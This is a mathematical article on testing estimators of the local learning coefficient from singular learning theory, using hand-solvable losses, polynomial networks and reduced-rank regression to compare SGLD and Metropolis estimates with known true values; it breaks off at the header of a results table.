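# Testing estimators of the local learning coefficient on models whose true value is known

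## The learning coefficient, its estimator and what a test needs

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a minimum of a loss function, which scores how badly a model with given parameters fits its data. It measures how fast the set of nearly optimal parameters around the minimum shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. A low value means that many changes to the parameters barely change the loss; mathematicians call such a minimum degenerate. The concept comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameters can produce the same predictions.

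In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to estimate the LLC of a large network by drawing random parameters near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. They applied it to an image classifier and to language models, and other researchers have since tracked the estimate through the training of language models with up to 100 million parameters. Nobody can compute the true coefficient of such a network, so these estimates can't be checked directly. Researchers can instead test the estimator on models simple enough that the true coefficient can be derived mathematically.

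### How volume shrinks near a minimum

Let w stand for the model's d parameters, L(w) for the population loss (the average over the whole distribution that the data come from) and w* for a minimum of L. Take a small ball around w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in it whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the LLC. The integer m is the multiplicity; when it equals 1 the logarithm drops out. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the law for a whole parameter space, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of one minimum. They also read λ as an amount of information: once the error is small, halving it takes λ more bits to specify the parameters.

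At a non-degenerate minimum, the loss curves upward in every direction, so the points within tolerance fill an ellipsoid with d axes. The length of each axis is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Steeper curvature changes c but not the exponent. For example, with two parameters and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.

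At a degenerate minimum the loss is flat to second order in at least one direction, and λ falls below d/2. Lau and colleagues use the example w₁²w₂⁴. Suppose both parameters lie between −1 and 1. If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), every value of w₁ keeps the loss within the tolerance ε. For larger |w₂|, |w₁| must stay below √ε/w₂². The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 reduces this area by a factor of only about ten, compared with 10,000 for the disc.

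The multiplicity can exceed 1, as it does for w₁²w₂². The same calculation gives an area of 2√ε(−log ε) + 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm varies so slowly that, over any range of tolerances an experiment can reach, its effect looks much like a slightly smaller exponent. This matters because the estimator below has no separate term for m.

### One minimum or all of them

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is exactly zero everywhere on both axes, but these minima do not all have the same LLC. Near (0, 1), the factor w₂⁴ is close to 1 and the loss behaves like w₁², so the LLC there is 1/2. Near (1, 0), the loss behaves like w₂⁴, so the LLC is 1/4.

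The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among all global minima, here 1/4. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). It governs the volume law for the whole parameter space because the region whose volume shrinks slowest eventually contains nearly all the volume. Most published formulas give this global value. When an estimator is tested at an arbitrary minimum, the global value is only a lower bound on the LLC there, so an estimate above it may be exactly right.

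### The estimator

In practice one has n data points and the empirical loss L_n(w), the average negative log-likelihood on those points. The estimator samples w from a tempered posterior, a distribution with density proportional to a prior times exp(−nβL_n(w)). The inverse temperature β is usually 1/log n, which makes the distribution much broader than the ordinary Bayesian posterior, where β = 1. The estimate is

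λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

with E the average over the tempered posterior.

A short calculation shows why the rise in loss can be used to estimate the volume exponent λ. If we ignore sampling noise in the data and assume V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the density of volume at excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Weighting this density by exp(−nβt) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ. In a quadratic bowl, each of the d directions contributes one half, which gives the expected value λ = d/2.

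The choice β = 1/log n comes from model selection. Bayesian statisticians compare models by the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data after averaging over its prior. For singular models it grows as

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded random term

where w₀ is an optimal parameter. In a non-degenerate model λ log n is the familiar penalty (d/2) log n of the Bayesian information criterion. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that the average of nL_n(w) at this one temperature matches the free energy in its two leading terms, which spares the statistician a much more expensive integral. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) and dividing by log n isolates λ.

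Two engineering steps turn this into something that runs on a large network. The sampler has to stay near w*, so Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centred there, and the density becomes proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is the localization strength. They then draw samples by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the parameters by

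Δw = −(η/2) [nβ g(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ

Here g(w) is the gradient of the average loss on a small random batch of data, η is the step size and ξ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the parameters toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward w*, and the noise moves them randomly. After discarding the samples from a burn-in period, one averages the remaining batch losses to estimate E[L_n(w)]. Each draw takes roughly as much compute as one training step.

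### What the theorem covers

For exact averages over the tempered posterior on a compact (closed and bounded) parameter set, with β = 1/log n, Watanabe proved that

E[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n + U_n √(λ log n / 2) + a bounded random term

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero that depends on the dataset. Dividing by log n gives λ̂ = λ + U_n √(λ/(2 log n)), plus a remainder of order 1/log n. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, state the consequence for a single minimum: the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, provided the region around w* contains no lower loss and no equally good minimum that is more degenerate. There are technical conditions as well. The log-likelihood has to be analytic in the parameters, and its fluctuations have to stay in proportion to its mean. That last condition holds automatically if some setting of the model reproduces the true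 distribution exactly, which an experimenter can arrange by generating the data from the model.

*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) restates Watanabe's result that the expected value is correct up to a bounded term. λ̂ could therefore have a bias of order 1/log n, which shrinks slowly, since log n is only about 13.8 when n is a million.

More seriously, the estimator people run is not the one in the theorem. Its Gaussian prior never reaches zero, so the region is not compact. Lau and colleagues show that the Gaussian version has its own coefficient, and they conjecture that it equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave open. The example w₁²w₂⁴ suggests that one condition is that γ must grow with n for the estimate to remain local in the limit. Suppose the prior is centred at (0, 1), where the LLC is 1/2, and γ is held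 fixed. The prior penalizes the line w₂ = 0 by a constant factor, while the relative volume of low-loss points near that line grows like (nβ)^(1/4). With enough data, nearly all the probability moves there, and a perfect sampler would return about 1/4.

The other departure from the theorem is SGLD. The theorem assumes exact averages, whereas SGLD takes a finite number of finite-sized steps with noisy gradients. Existing proofs that SGLD converges restrict how fast the gradient can grow far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks (DLNs), which compute a plain product of matrices, violate those restrictions if they have two or more layers. With N layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly, and under such growth the full-gradient version of the algorithm provably diverges. In practice the chains often stay near w*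 and return sensible values, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the reason as an open problem. The main argument for testing the practical estimator empirically is therefore that the theory doesn't guarantee it works on the models where it can be checked.

### Why true values are rare

An exact λ requires a resolution of singularities. This is a change of variables w = g(u), usually in several overlapping patches called charts, that turns the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) into a product of even powers in each chart:

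K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

The change of variables also scales volume by a factor proportional to |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. Each variable with a positive k_j gives the ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). λ is the smallest ratio over all variables and charts, and m is the largest number of variables that attain it in a single chart. The function w₁²w₂⁴ needs no change of variables. Its ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4.

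Watanabe works through a less obvious case, a small neural network with parameters a, b, c and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Resolving the singularity takes four charts. One of them keeps a and b and replaces c with a new variable v, where c = ab(bv − 1). Then ab + c = ab²v, so K = a²b⁴(v² + 1), and the stretching factor is |ab²|. The factor v² + 1 is never zero, so it doesn't affect the ratios. The ratio for a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the ratio for b is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other chart gives a smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4, half of the d/2 = 3/2 that a non-degenerate minimum would have.

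Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a resolution always exists, and a procedure can find one in finitely many steps. But resolving even a three-parameter example took four charts, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the problem intractable for general networks. Real data add a second obstacle because λ depends on the true distribution as well as on the model, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs or text.

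What remains is a list of special families whose structure mathematicians have exploited. Watanabe, in the 2022 review, names

- certain neural networks and matrix factorizations, including the non-negative kind;
- mixtures of normal, Poisson and multinomial distributions;
- Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models and latent Dirichlet allocation, a model of topics in text.

The 2012 paper adds reduced-rank regression (linear regression through a product of two matrices), binomial mixtures and Bayesian networks. According to Lau and colleagues, some of this work calculated the coefficient exactly and some only bounded it, and a bound is a much weaker check on an estimator. DLNs are the only family on which anyone has tested the estimator at the scale of modern networks. Miki Aoyagi published the global coefficient of DLNs in 2024, and in the same year Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi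 published results that can be used to compute the LLC at individual minima.

In a clean test, therefore, the experimenter chooses the true function so that w* is a global minimum by construction. The test also needs a reference value for that particular w*, and this second requirement is harder to meet.

### Where an estimate can go wrong

Finite data are one source of error, because the volume law describes the limit ε → 0, while the tempered posterior concentrates where the loss is about λ log n/n above the minimum. At that height, terms that vanish in the limit can still matter, and a direction with very slight curvature still looks flat. A multiplicity above 1 lowers the estimate by roughly (m−1)/log(nβ), and the particular dataset adds the random term U_n. The choice of baseline parameter also matters. A trained parameter fits the sample better than the true w* does, so subtracting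 its lower loss raises the estimate. Lau and colleagues tried both in DLNs and found that using the trained one did no harm.

Localization can fail in two ways. If γ is too large, the prior keeps the sampler so close to w* that the loss hardly rises, and the estimate reflects the prior more than the loss landscape. If γ is too small, the sampler can move to a more degenerate minimum. When w* is not quite a minimum, as often happens after real training, the sampler may also reach a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

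An SGLD chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the excess loss then has to rise to its equilibrium level. Lau and colleagues warn that if the steps are too few or too small, it doesn't get there and the estimate is too low. Even a gentle upward slope in the recorded losses can mean a serious underestimate. Steps that are too large make the estimate too high because numerical error inflates the loss, and sometimes the chain overflows and returns no number. Because the two errors have opposite signs, they can cancel, so a correct average at one step size is weak evidence that the chain sampled the right distribution.

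### Scoring the estimates

The usual score is the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. If the true coefficient is 50, an estimate of 45 has a relative error of 0.1 and an estimate of 60 has one of −0.2. The error cannot exceed 1 if the estimate is non-negative, but it has no lower bound, so a few chains that greatly overestimate the coefficient can pull down an average.

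Hitchcock and Hoogland report the mean and standard deviation of the relative error over many networks, and the order preservation rate, which is the share of pairs of minima that the estimates rank in the same order as the true coefficients. These measures can disagree. Suppose three minima have coefficients 10, 11 and 12. An estimator that returns 8, 8.8 and 9.6 is 20% too low every time, but the standard deviation of its relative error is zero and it ranks every pair correctly. One that returns 12, 11 and 10 has a mean relative error close to zero, about −0.01, but ranks every pair in the wrong order.

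Which score matters depends on how the estimates will be used. Lau and colleagues had no true value for ResNet18, the image classifier in their experiments, so they compared estimates only between training runs that differed in one setting. A constant bias does not affect such comparisons, but scatter larger than the difference between two runs makes them useless. The order-preservation rate is the most relevant score for this use, but it also depends on which networks are tested. Even a poor sampler can easily rank networks whose true coefficients differ by factors of ten, while successive checkpoints of one network may differ by only a few per cent.

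## Loss functions that can be solved by hand

Two losses are simple enough that the estimator's result can be calculated exactly. One is ½hw², which has a single direction with curvature h, and the other is w₁²w₂², the simplest loss with a multiplicity above 1. Below, t stands for nβ, the factor that multiplies the loss in the tempered posterior. The numerical examples assume n = 1,000,000 data points and β = 1/log n, so t is about 72,400.

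### What localization removes

The quadratic loss has its minimum at w = 0 and a true coefficient of ½. With localization strength γ, the sampler's target density is proportional to exp(−½(th + γ)w²), a normal distribution with variance 1/(th + γ). The mean excess loss is half of h times that variance, and multiplying by t gives

λ̂ = ½ · th/(th + γ)

The estimate is therefore too low even with perfect sampling. The shortfall is negligible when th is much larger than γ, and it reaches one half when th equals γ. At γ = 1 that happens at a curvature of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and at γ = 100 at about 1.4 × 10⁻³. An exactly flat direction correctly contributes zero. The error affects directions that curve slightly, because the prior confines the sampler more tightly than the loss does.

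### What the chain adds and leaves out

Write a for th + γ. With exact gradients, one SGLD step of size η on this loss is

w_new = (1 − ηa/2) w + √η ξ

The noise ξ is independent of w, so if v is the variance of w before the step, the variance afterwards is (1 − ηa/2)²v + η. Setting the two equal gives the variance at which the chain settles:

v = (1/a) · 1/(1 − ηa/4)

The correct variance is 1/a. Discretization multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − ηa/4), and λ̂ is proportional to the variance, so the estimate is always too high by the same factor. The excess is 5% when ηa is 0.19 and 100% when ηa is 2. The factor is infinite at ηa = 4, and beyond that each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it started.

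A chain that starts at the minimum has zero variance at first and takes time to spread out. After T steps of the recursion, its variance is the settled variance times 1 − (1 − ηa/2)^(2T), or approximately 1 − exp(−ηaT) when ηa is small. The loss reaches 63% of its final level at ηaT = 1 and 95% at ηaT = 3.

Those percentages refer to the last step. The average over the whole chain reaches 68% at ηaT = 3 and 95% only at ηaT = 20. Discarding a burn-in period matters so much because it removes the low early values that pull this average down.

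### One step size for two directions

Now add a second direction. Let the steep one have h = 1 and the shallow one h = 10⁻⁴, so that the true coefficient is ½ + ½ = 1. A perfect sampler with γ = 1 would return 0.94, because localization lowers the shallow direction's share to 0.44. The formulas give these values after 10,000 steps:

| Step size η | Steep direction (true ½) | Shallow direction (true ½) | Total (true 1) |
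|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 | 0.43 | 5.68 |

At η = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the estimate is 37% too high in the steep direction and 38% too low in the shallow one. These errors nearly cancel, so the total is almost exactly right. Someone who tuned the step size to match a known coefficient would choose this value, but it would give the wrong total on any network with a different mix of curvatures.

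Estimating both directions accurately takes more steps. Holding the discretization error to 5% requires η below 0.19/a for the steepest direction, and holding the short-chain error to 5% requires ηaT above 3 for the shallowest. The number of steps needed to meet both conditions is about 16 times the ratio of the largest a to the smallest, or roughly 138,000 here. A stronger prior reduces this ratio. With γ = 100, about 10,600 steps would be enough, but the shallow direction would then contribute only 0.03 however long the chain ran, even though the loss trace would look flat.

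Lau and colleagues detect steps that are too large using the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a sampler that corrects numerical error by rejecting some of its steps. They compute this probability for each SGLD step and recommend a step size at which it averages between 0.9 and 0.95.

For a quadratic direction, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio for a move from w to w′ is (ηa²/8)(w² − w′²). At η = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the average acceptance probability in the two-direction example is about 0.92, which is inside the recommended range despite the 37% error. The check becomes stricter as more directions share the highest curvature. With 100 equally steep directions, the same step size gives an average of about 0.6. In both cases the check is insensitive to the shallow direction, so it can't replace checking whether the loss is still rising.

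### Noise in the data and in the batches

The calculation so far treats the loss as exact. With noisy data, the minimum of L_n sits slightly away from the true parameter. Near a non-degenerate minimum of a model that contains the true distribution, and up to a constant,

nL_n(w) ≈ ½nhw² − √(nh) ζw

where ζ is a standard normal variable fixed by the dataset. If localization is negligible and the baseline is the true parameter w = 0, a perfect sampler returns ½ − ζ²/(2 log n). The average of ζ² is 1, so the estimate is too low by a fraction 1/log n on average, or 7% at a million data points. Taking the minimum of L_n as the baseline removes the error completely.

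The trained parameter is therefore the better baseline in non-degenerate directions. Lau and colleagues found that using it does no harm in deep linear networks, but this provides little evidence about the effect here because they generated labels without noise, which makes ζ zero.

Noisy labels also make minibatch gradients noisy. In the same setting, the gradient on a batch of B examples has variance h/B at the minimum. This adds η²t²h/(4B) to the variance of w at every step and multiplies the settled estimate by a further 1 + ηt²h/(4B). With h = 1, batches of 500 and η = 10⁻⁶, that factor is about 3.6, whereas discretization alone would cause an error of only 2%. Keeping the extra error below 5% requires a step size of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The extra error grows with t², so it is much smaller for small datasets. Noiseless labels avoid it almost entirely because every example's gradient is zero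 at the true parameter.

### Where the logarithm does not go away

The loss w₁²w₂² has λ = ½ and m = 2. Its zeros are the two axes, which cross at the origin. The estimate at the origin is biased even with a perfect sampler and noiseless data.

Let Z(t) be the average of exp(−tK(w)) over the prior, where K is the excess loss. Differentiating log Z with respect to t gives −E[K], so the estimate tE[K] equals −t times that derivative. The volume law implies that Z(t) is proportional to t^(−λ)(log t)^(m−1) for large t, and therefore

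λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t

Here that is ½ − 1/11.19, or about 0.41. The constant inside the logarithm matters at this size, and for a Gaussian prior with γ = 1 it can be found exactly. Integrating over w₁ leaves a factor 1/√(1 + 2tw₂²), and the remaining integral over w₂ is a standard Bessel function. For large t,

Z(t) ≈ c · t^(−1/2) · (log(16t) − 0.577)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. Differentiating gives

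λ̂ = ½ − 1/(log(16t) − 0.577)

which is about 0.425, or 15% too low. More data barely helps. A billion data points give 0.450, still 10% too low, and bringing the error down to 5% takes about 10¹⁸.

Increasing γ makes the error larger, because it replaces t by t/γ² inside the logarithm. The estimate falls to 0.386 at γ = 10 and to about 0.28 at γ = 100. It falls because the prior cuts off the long regions of low loss along the axes that produce the logarithm. The localization formula for the quadratic does not explain this drop, since no direction here has a small positive curvature at the minimum.

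Using several temperatures doesn't remove this bias either. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) describes an estimator that measures the average of nL_n at each of several values of β and fits a straight line to those averages against 1/β. Watanabe had shown that the slope approaches λ. The method needs no baseline loss, so it avoids the error of 1/log n from noisy data. But on w₁²w₂², the slope at the same temperature is 0.420, slightly further from ½ than the ordinary estimate.

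A real chain also has to move along the arms. The loss is zero there, so only the noise and the prior move the chain, and it needs γηT of about 3 to cover the arms. With γ = 1 and η = 10⁻⁵, that takes 300,000 steps. But the curvature across the arm is 2s² at a distance s from the origin along one axis. The discretization factor is already 1.57 at s = 1, and the steps become unstable beyond s = 1.66, a distance that a sampler with γ = 1 will sometimes reach. A chain can therefore look stable for 10,000 steps because it has stayed near the origin, then diverge when run long enough to equilibrate. Moving along a flat direction to a place where the loss is too steep for the step size is one way a chain can develop the divergence that Hitchcock and Hoogland warn of.

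### Very flat minima

Both examples fit a more general formula. Suppose that K is homogeneous of degree D, meaning that doubling all d parameters multiplies the loss by 2^D. Integration by parts then gives, for a perfect sampler,

λ̂ = (d − γE‖w‖²)/D

For a single parameter with K = w^D, the true coefficient is 1/D, so the relative error is γE[w²]. The sampler spreads further around a flatter minimum, so the prior distorts the estimate more. At γ = 1, the error is 0.1% for w⁴, 8% for w¹⁶ and 21% for w⁶².

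High powers like these also occur in regression models and neural networks. Lau and colleagues construct a regression model that blends two functions as w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). Near w = 0, where the model computes f₂, the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and the coefficient is 1/16. The loss is quadratic near w = 1, where the model computes f₁, and the coefficient there is ½. Repeating the same weights through several layers produces even higher powers, and the main published test of the estimator on polynomial losses uses such networks.

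### Tests on polynomial networks

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact learning coefficient at the origin for any polynomial loss in two parameters with rational coefficients. The algorithm uses the Newton polygon, which is the convex hull of the points (α, β) for each term θ₁^α θ₂^β and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the learning coefficient is 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴, the only point is (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and λ = 1/4, as found earlier.

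The rule can fail when an edge of the polygon hides a repeated factor. The algorithm then changes variables and tries again, with a proven limit on the number of attempts. The simplest network in the paper needs one such change. It multiplies its two inputs by the matrix with rows (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁²) and (θ₁², θ₂²), and its loss at the origin has the same coefficient as

(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴

Substituting u = θ₁ + θ₂ turns the leading terms into u² + 3θ₁⁴, so the coefficient is λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾. Reading λ directly from the Newton polygon in the original variables would incorrectly give 1.

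Deeper networks apply the same matrix again after raising each intermediate value to a power r. All the exact values in the paper agree with λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)) for L layers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues then estimated the coefficients by SGLD with γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps. For r = 2 they obtained:

| Layers | Lowest degree of the loss | True λ | Estimate | Relative error |
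|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 14 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 30 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 62 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

With r = 3, the errors at two to four layers were between 57% and 63%, and with r = 4 they were 38% at two layers and 47% at three. Every estimate was too low. In the three largest configurations, the chains became numerically unstable and produced no estimate, and the exact algorithm did not finish within an hour. On the one-layer network, the exact algorithm took about 0.05 seconds, compared with more than seven minutes for SGLD, though on different hardware.

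The settings suggest that short chains are a large part of the problem. If the sampler follows the update above, γηT is 0.1, so a parameter affected only by the prior reaches about 10% of its equilibrium variance. Its typical distance from the origin at the end of the run is 0.3. For the one-parameter loss w⁶² with a million data points, the loss has little effect until the parameter is about 0.8 from the origin, and such a chain would be beyond that distance at its last step less than 1% of the time. The five-layer network has two parameters and different constants, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why the same settings do worse as the minimum gets flatter. A perfect sampler would also fall short on w⁶², but only by the 21% calculated above, which is much less than 75%.

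Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that they used one fixed set of settings and that the estimator is sensitive to this choice. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how well a tuned estimator could do on these networks. It is better evidence of what happens when someone uses the same settings on models of very different degeneracy, because a user who didn't know the true value would see nothing wrong with the five-layer run's output of 0.006.

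The estimates were better at ranking the networks than at matching the true values. A one-layer network takes no powers, so its entries for r = 2, 3 and 4 are the same model, which leaves ten distinct networks and 45 pairs. The estimates put 42 of the pairs (93%) in the right order. In the other three, the true coefficients differed by a factor of 1.4 or less. The success rate is less impressive given that the coefficients span a factor of 40, which makes most pairs easy to order.

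The experiment used devinterp, a Python library from the research group Timaeus that is used in many LLC studies. In *DevInterp*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Wang (2024) warn that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science" and direct users to example notebooks for diagnosing chains and choosing settings.

### A mixture model sampled more carefully

Estimates erred downward in the polynomial tests, but they can also err upward. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Imai (2019) found overestimates when fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single one, for which the true coefficient is ¾. He used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampler that corrects its own discretization error, and simulated 1,000 datasets at each sample size.

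His estimator multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)². This estimates λ because the excess loss approximately follows a gamma distribution with variance λ/(nβ)². Like the slope method, the estimator needs no baseline. Its average was 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000, which are 11% and 2% too high.

Estimates from individual datasets varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Averaging over 100 datasets reduced this to 0.013, but the mean at 1,000 data points was still 0.763, because averaging reduces the random part of the finite-data error and not the bias.

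The slope method needs samples at two temperatures. Imai also tested a shortcut that samples at one temperature and reweights the draws to imitate the other. Running the sampler separately at each temperature gave 0.777 with 1,000 data points. The shortcut gave 1.026, an overestimate of 37%, and 1.430 when the two temperatures were closer together. The reweighted average depends heavily on a few draws with unusually low loss, which a finite run may never produce.

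## Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression predicts N outputs from M inputs through a layer of H hidden units:

y = W₂W₁x + noise

W₁ is an H × M matrix and W₂ is N × H. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so the product W₂W₁ has rank at most H. The true product C has rank r, which may be smaller still. If the noise has unit variance and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the excess loss is

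K = ½‖W₂W₁ − C‖²

or half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. A different noise level or input distribution changes the constant in the volume law but not λ, as long as the inputs vary in every direction.

This is a two-layer DLN. An experimenter can make it as large as desired and still know its global coefficient exactly.

### The formula

Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, derived λ and m for every combination of M, N, H and r. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list the result as four cases. It is easier to read in terms of the spare dimensions a = M − r, b = N − r and c = H − r:

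λ = ½r(M + N − r) + ρ

The first term is half the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices. Even at the most degenerate minimum, the loss is quadratic in that many directions. The second term comes from the spare parts of W₁ and W₂, whose product has to be zero:

- If one of a, b and c is larger than the other two together, ρ is half the product of the other two, and m = 1.
- Otherwise ρ = [2(ab + bc + ca) − a² − b² − c²]/8, and m = 1. If a + b + c is odd, ρ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2.

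*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) tabulates the coefficients for three inputs and five outputs. With three hidden units, λ is 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 for true ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. At rank 2, the spare dimensions are 1 for the inputs, 3 for the outputs and 1 for the hidden units. Since 3 is more than 1 + 1, ρ is ½. The first term is 6, so λ = 6 + ½ = 6.5. The model has 24 parameters, so a non-degenerate minimum would have a coefficient of 12.

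When all the layers have width H, the formula becomes

λ = ½(2rH − r²) + 3(H − r)²/8

plus 1/8 when H − r is odd. The second term has a simple explanation. Let k = H − r, and suppose the spare k × k block of W₁ has rank p. Having that rank imposes (k − p)² independent conditions on the block. The spare block of W₂ must then send the p-dimensional output of W₁'s block to zero, which imposes kp more. The total is k² − kp + p², and each condition contributes one quadratic direction and therefore one half to the coefficient.

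The total is smallest at p = k/2, where it equals 3k²/4, and half of that is 3k²/8. If k is odd, the best choices of p are (k − 1)/2 and (k + 1)/2. Both add 1/4 to the total, and halving that gives the extra 1/8. This tie also explains the multiplicity, because two equally degenerate families of minima cross. For k = 1, the spare part of the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², and the two families are the axes.

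Counting conditions shows only that λ is no larger than this, since a crossing point could in principle be more degenerate than either family. Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem rules that out. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives the formula for more than two layers and shows that adding a bias vector to every layer raises λ by exactly half the number of outputs.

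### Minima of one loss with different coefficients

For H = 4 and r = 2, the formula gives 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. The model has 32 parameters, so d/2 is 16.

The LLC is 8 rather than 7.5 at any minimum where W₁ is invertible, as it almost always is when its entries are random. At such a minimum, W₂ equals CW₁⁻¹ and has rank 2. Near it, the 16 entries of the product P = W₂W₁ can replace the entries of W₂ as coordinates. The loss is then ½‖P − C‖², which is quadratic in 16 directions and flat in the other 16, so the LLC is 16/2 = 8.

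The singular values of W₁ and W₂ determine the curvatures at other minima. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. If W₁ has singular values σᵢ and W₂ has τⱼ, the curvatures are sixteen zeros and the sixteen sums σᵢ² + τⱼ², each of which is zero only when σᵢ and τⱼ are both zero.

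| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Quadratic directions | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 7.5 |

Where both ranks are 3, the loss is quadratic in 15 directions and flat in the other 17, so the coefficient is half of 15, or 7.5. In the last two rows, higher-order terms add 0.5 and 1.5 to half the number of quadratic directions.

At a minimum where W₁ is invertible, the local learning coefficient is 8, but the published formula gives 7.5. A correct estimate there would look 7% too high when compared with the formula, and an estimate of 7.5 would look correct despite being 6% too low.

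Weak localization can produce this false match. Let W₁ be the identity matrix, and let W₂ = C have ones in the first two diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. Let s be the bottom-right entry of W₁, and let u and v be the entries of W₂ that multiply it in the two all-zero rows of C. Together they contribute ½s²(u² + v²) to the loss. The learning coefficient of this term is 1 at s = 1 and ½ at s = 0. The other 14 quadratic directions add 7 in both cases.

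For a fixed s, the sampled u and v are normal with variance 1/(ts² + γ), where t is nβ as before. Averaging over u and v leaves s with a density proportional to

exp(−γ(s − 1)²/2) / (ts² + γ)

The prior favours s = 1, but with a million data points and γ = 1, the denominator falls from about 72,400 at s = 1 to 1 at s = 0. If the other directions behave as independent quadratics, a perfect sampler centred on the minimum whose true LLC is 8 gives estimates of 7.50 at γ = 1, 7.70 at γ = 10 and 7.99 at γ = 100.

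An SGLD chain would probably do better than the perfect sampler here because it wouldn't have time to reach s = 0. In 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁶, s moves by only about 0.1, and reaching equilibrium at γ = 1 would take around three million steps. The chain would return about 8.2, which is 3% too high because of discretization. So a short chain can give a better estimate of the LLC than the distribution it is supposed to sample from, but then the small number of steps is part of what keeps the chain near its starting point, which is meant to be γ's role.

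### Tests with the Metropolis algorithm

Statisticians tested estimates of the learning coefficient on this model years before anyone used SGLD to estimate it. They used the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes small random moves and accepts or rejects each one so that the samples have exactly the right distribution in the long run. The algorithm has no discretization error, but its estimates can still be inaccurate if the chain is too short.

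Watanabe included such a test in his 2012 paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which is the average of nL_n(w) at β = 1/log n. His model had six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. For each hidden width from 1 to 6, he ran the sampler on 100 datasets of 500 points. In each run, he discarded the first 50,000 steps and kept every hundredth step of the next 200,000.

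To estimate λ he used the slope method, with inverse temperatures 1/log n and 1.5/log n, and got the second average by reweighting the draws from the first. He also reported how far the WBIC exceeded the loss of the true distribution. Dividing that excess by log 500 gives the ordinary one-temperature estimate with the true parameter as its baseline:

| Width H | True λ | m | Slope estimate | Relative error | One-temperature estimate | Relative error |
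|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
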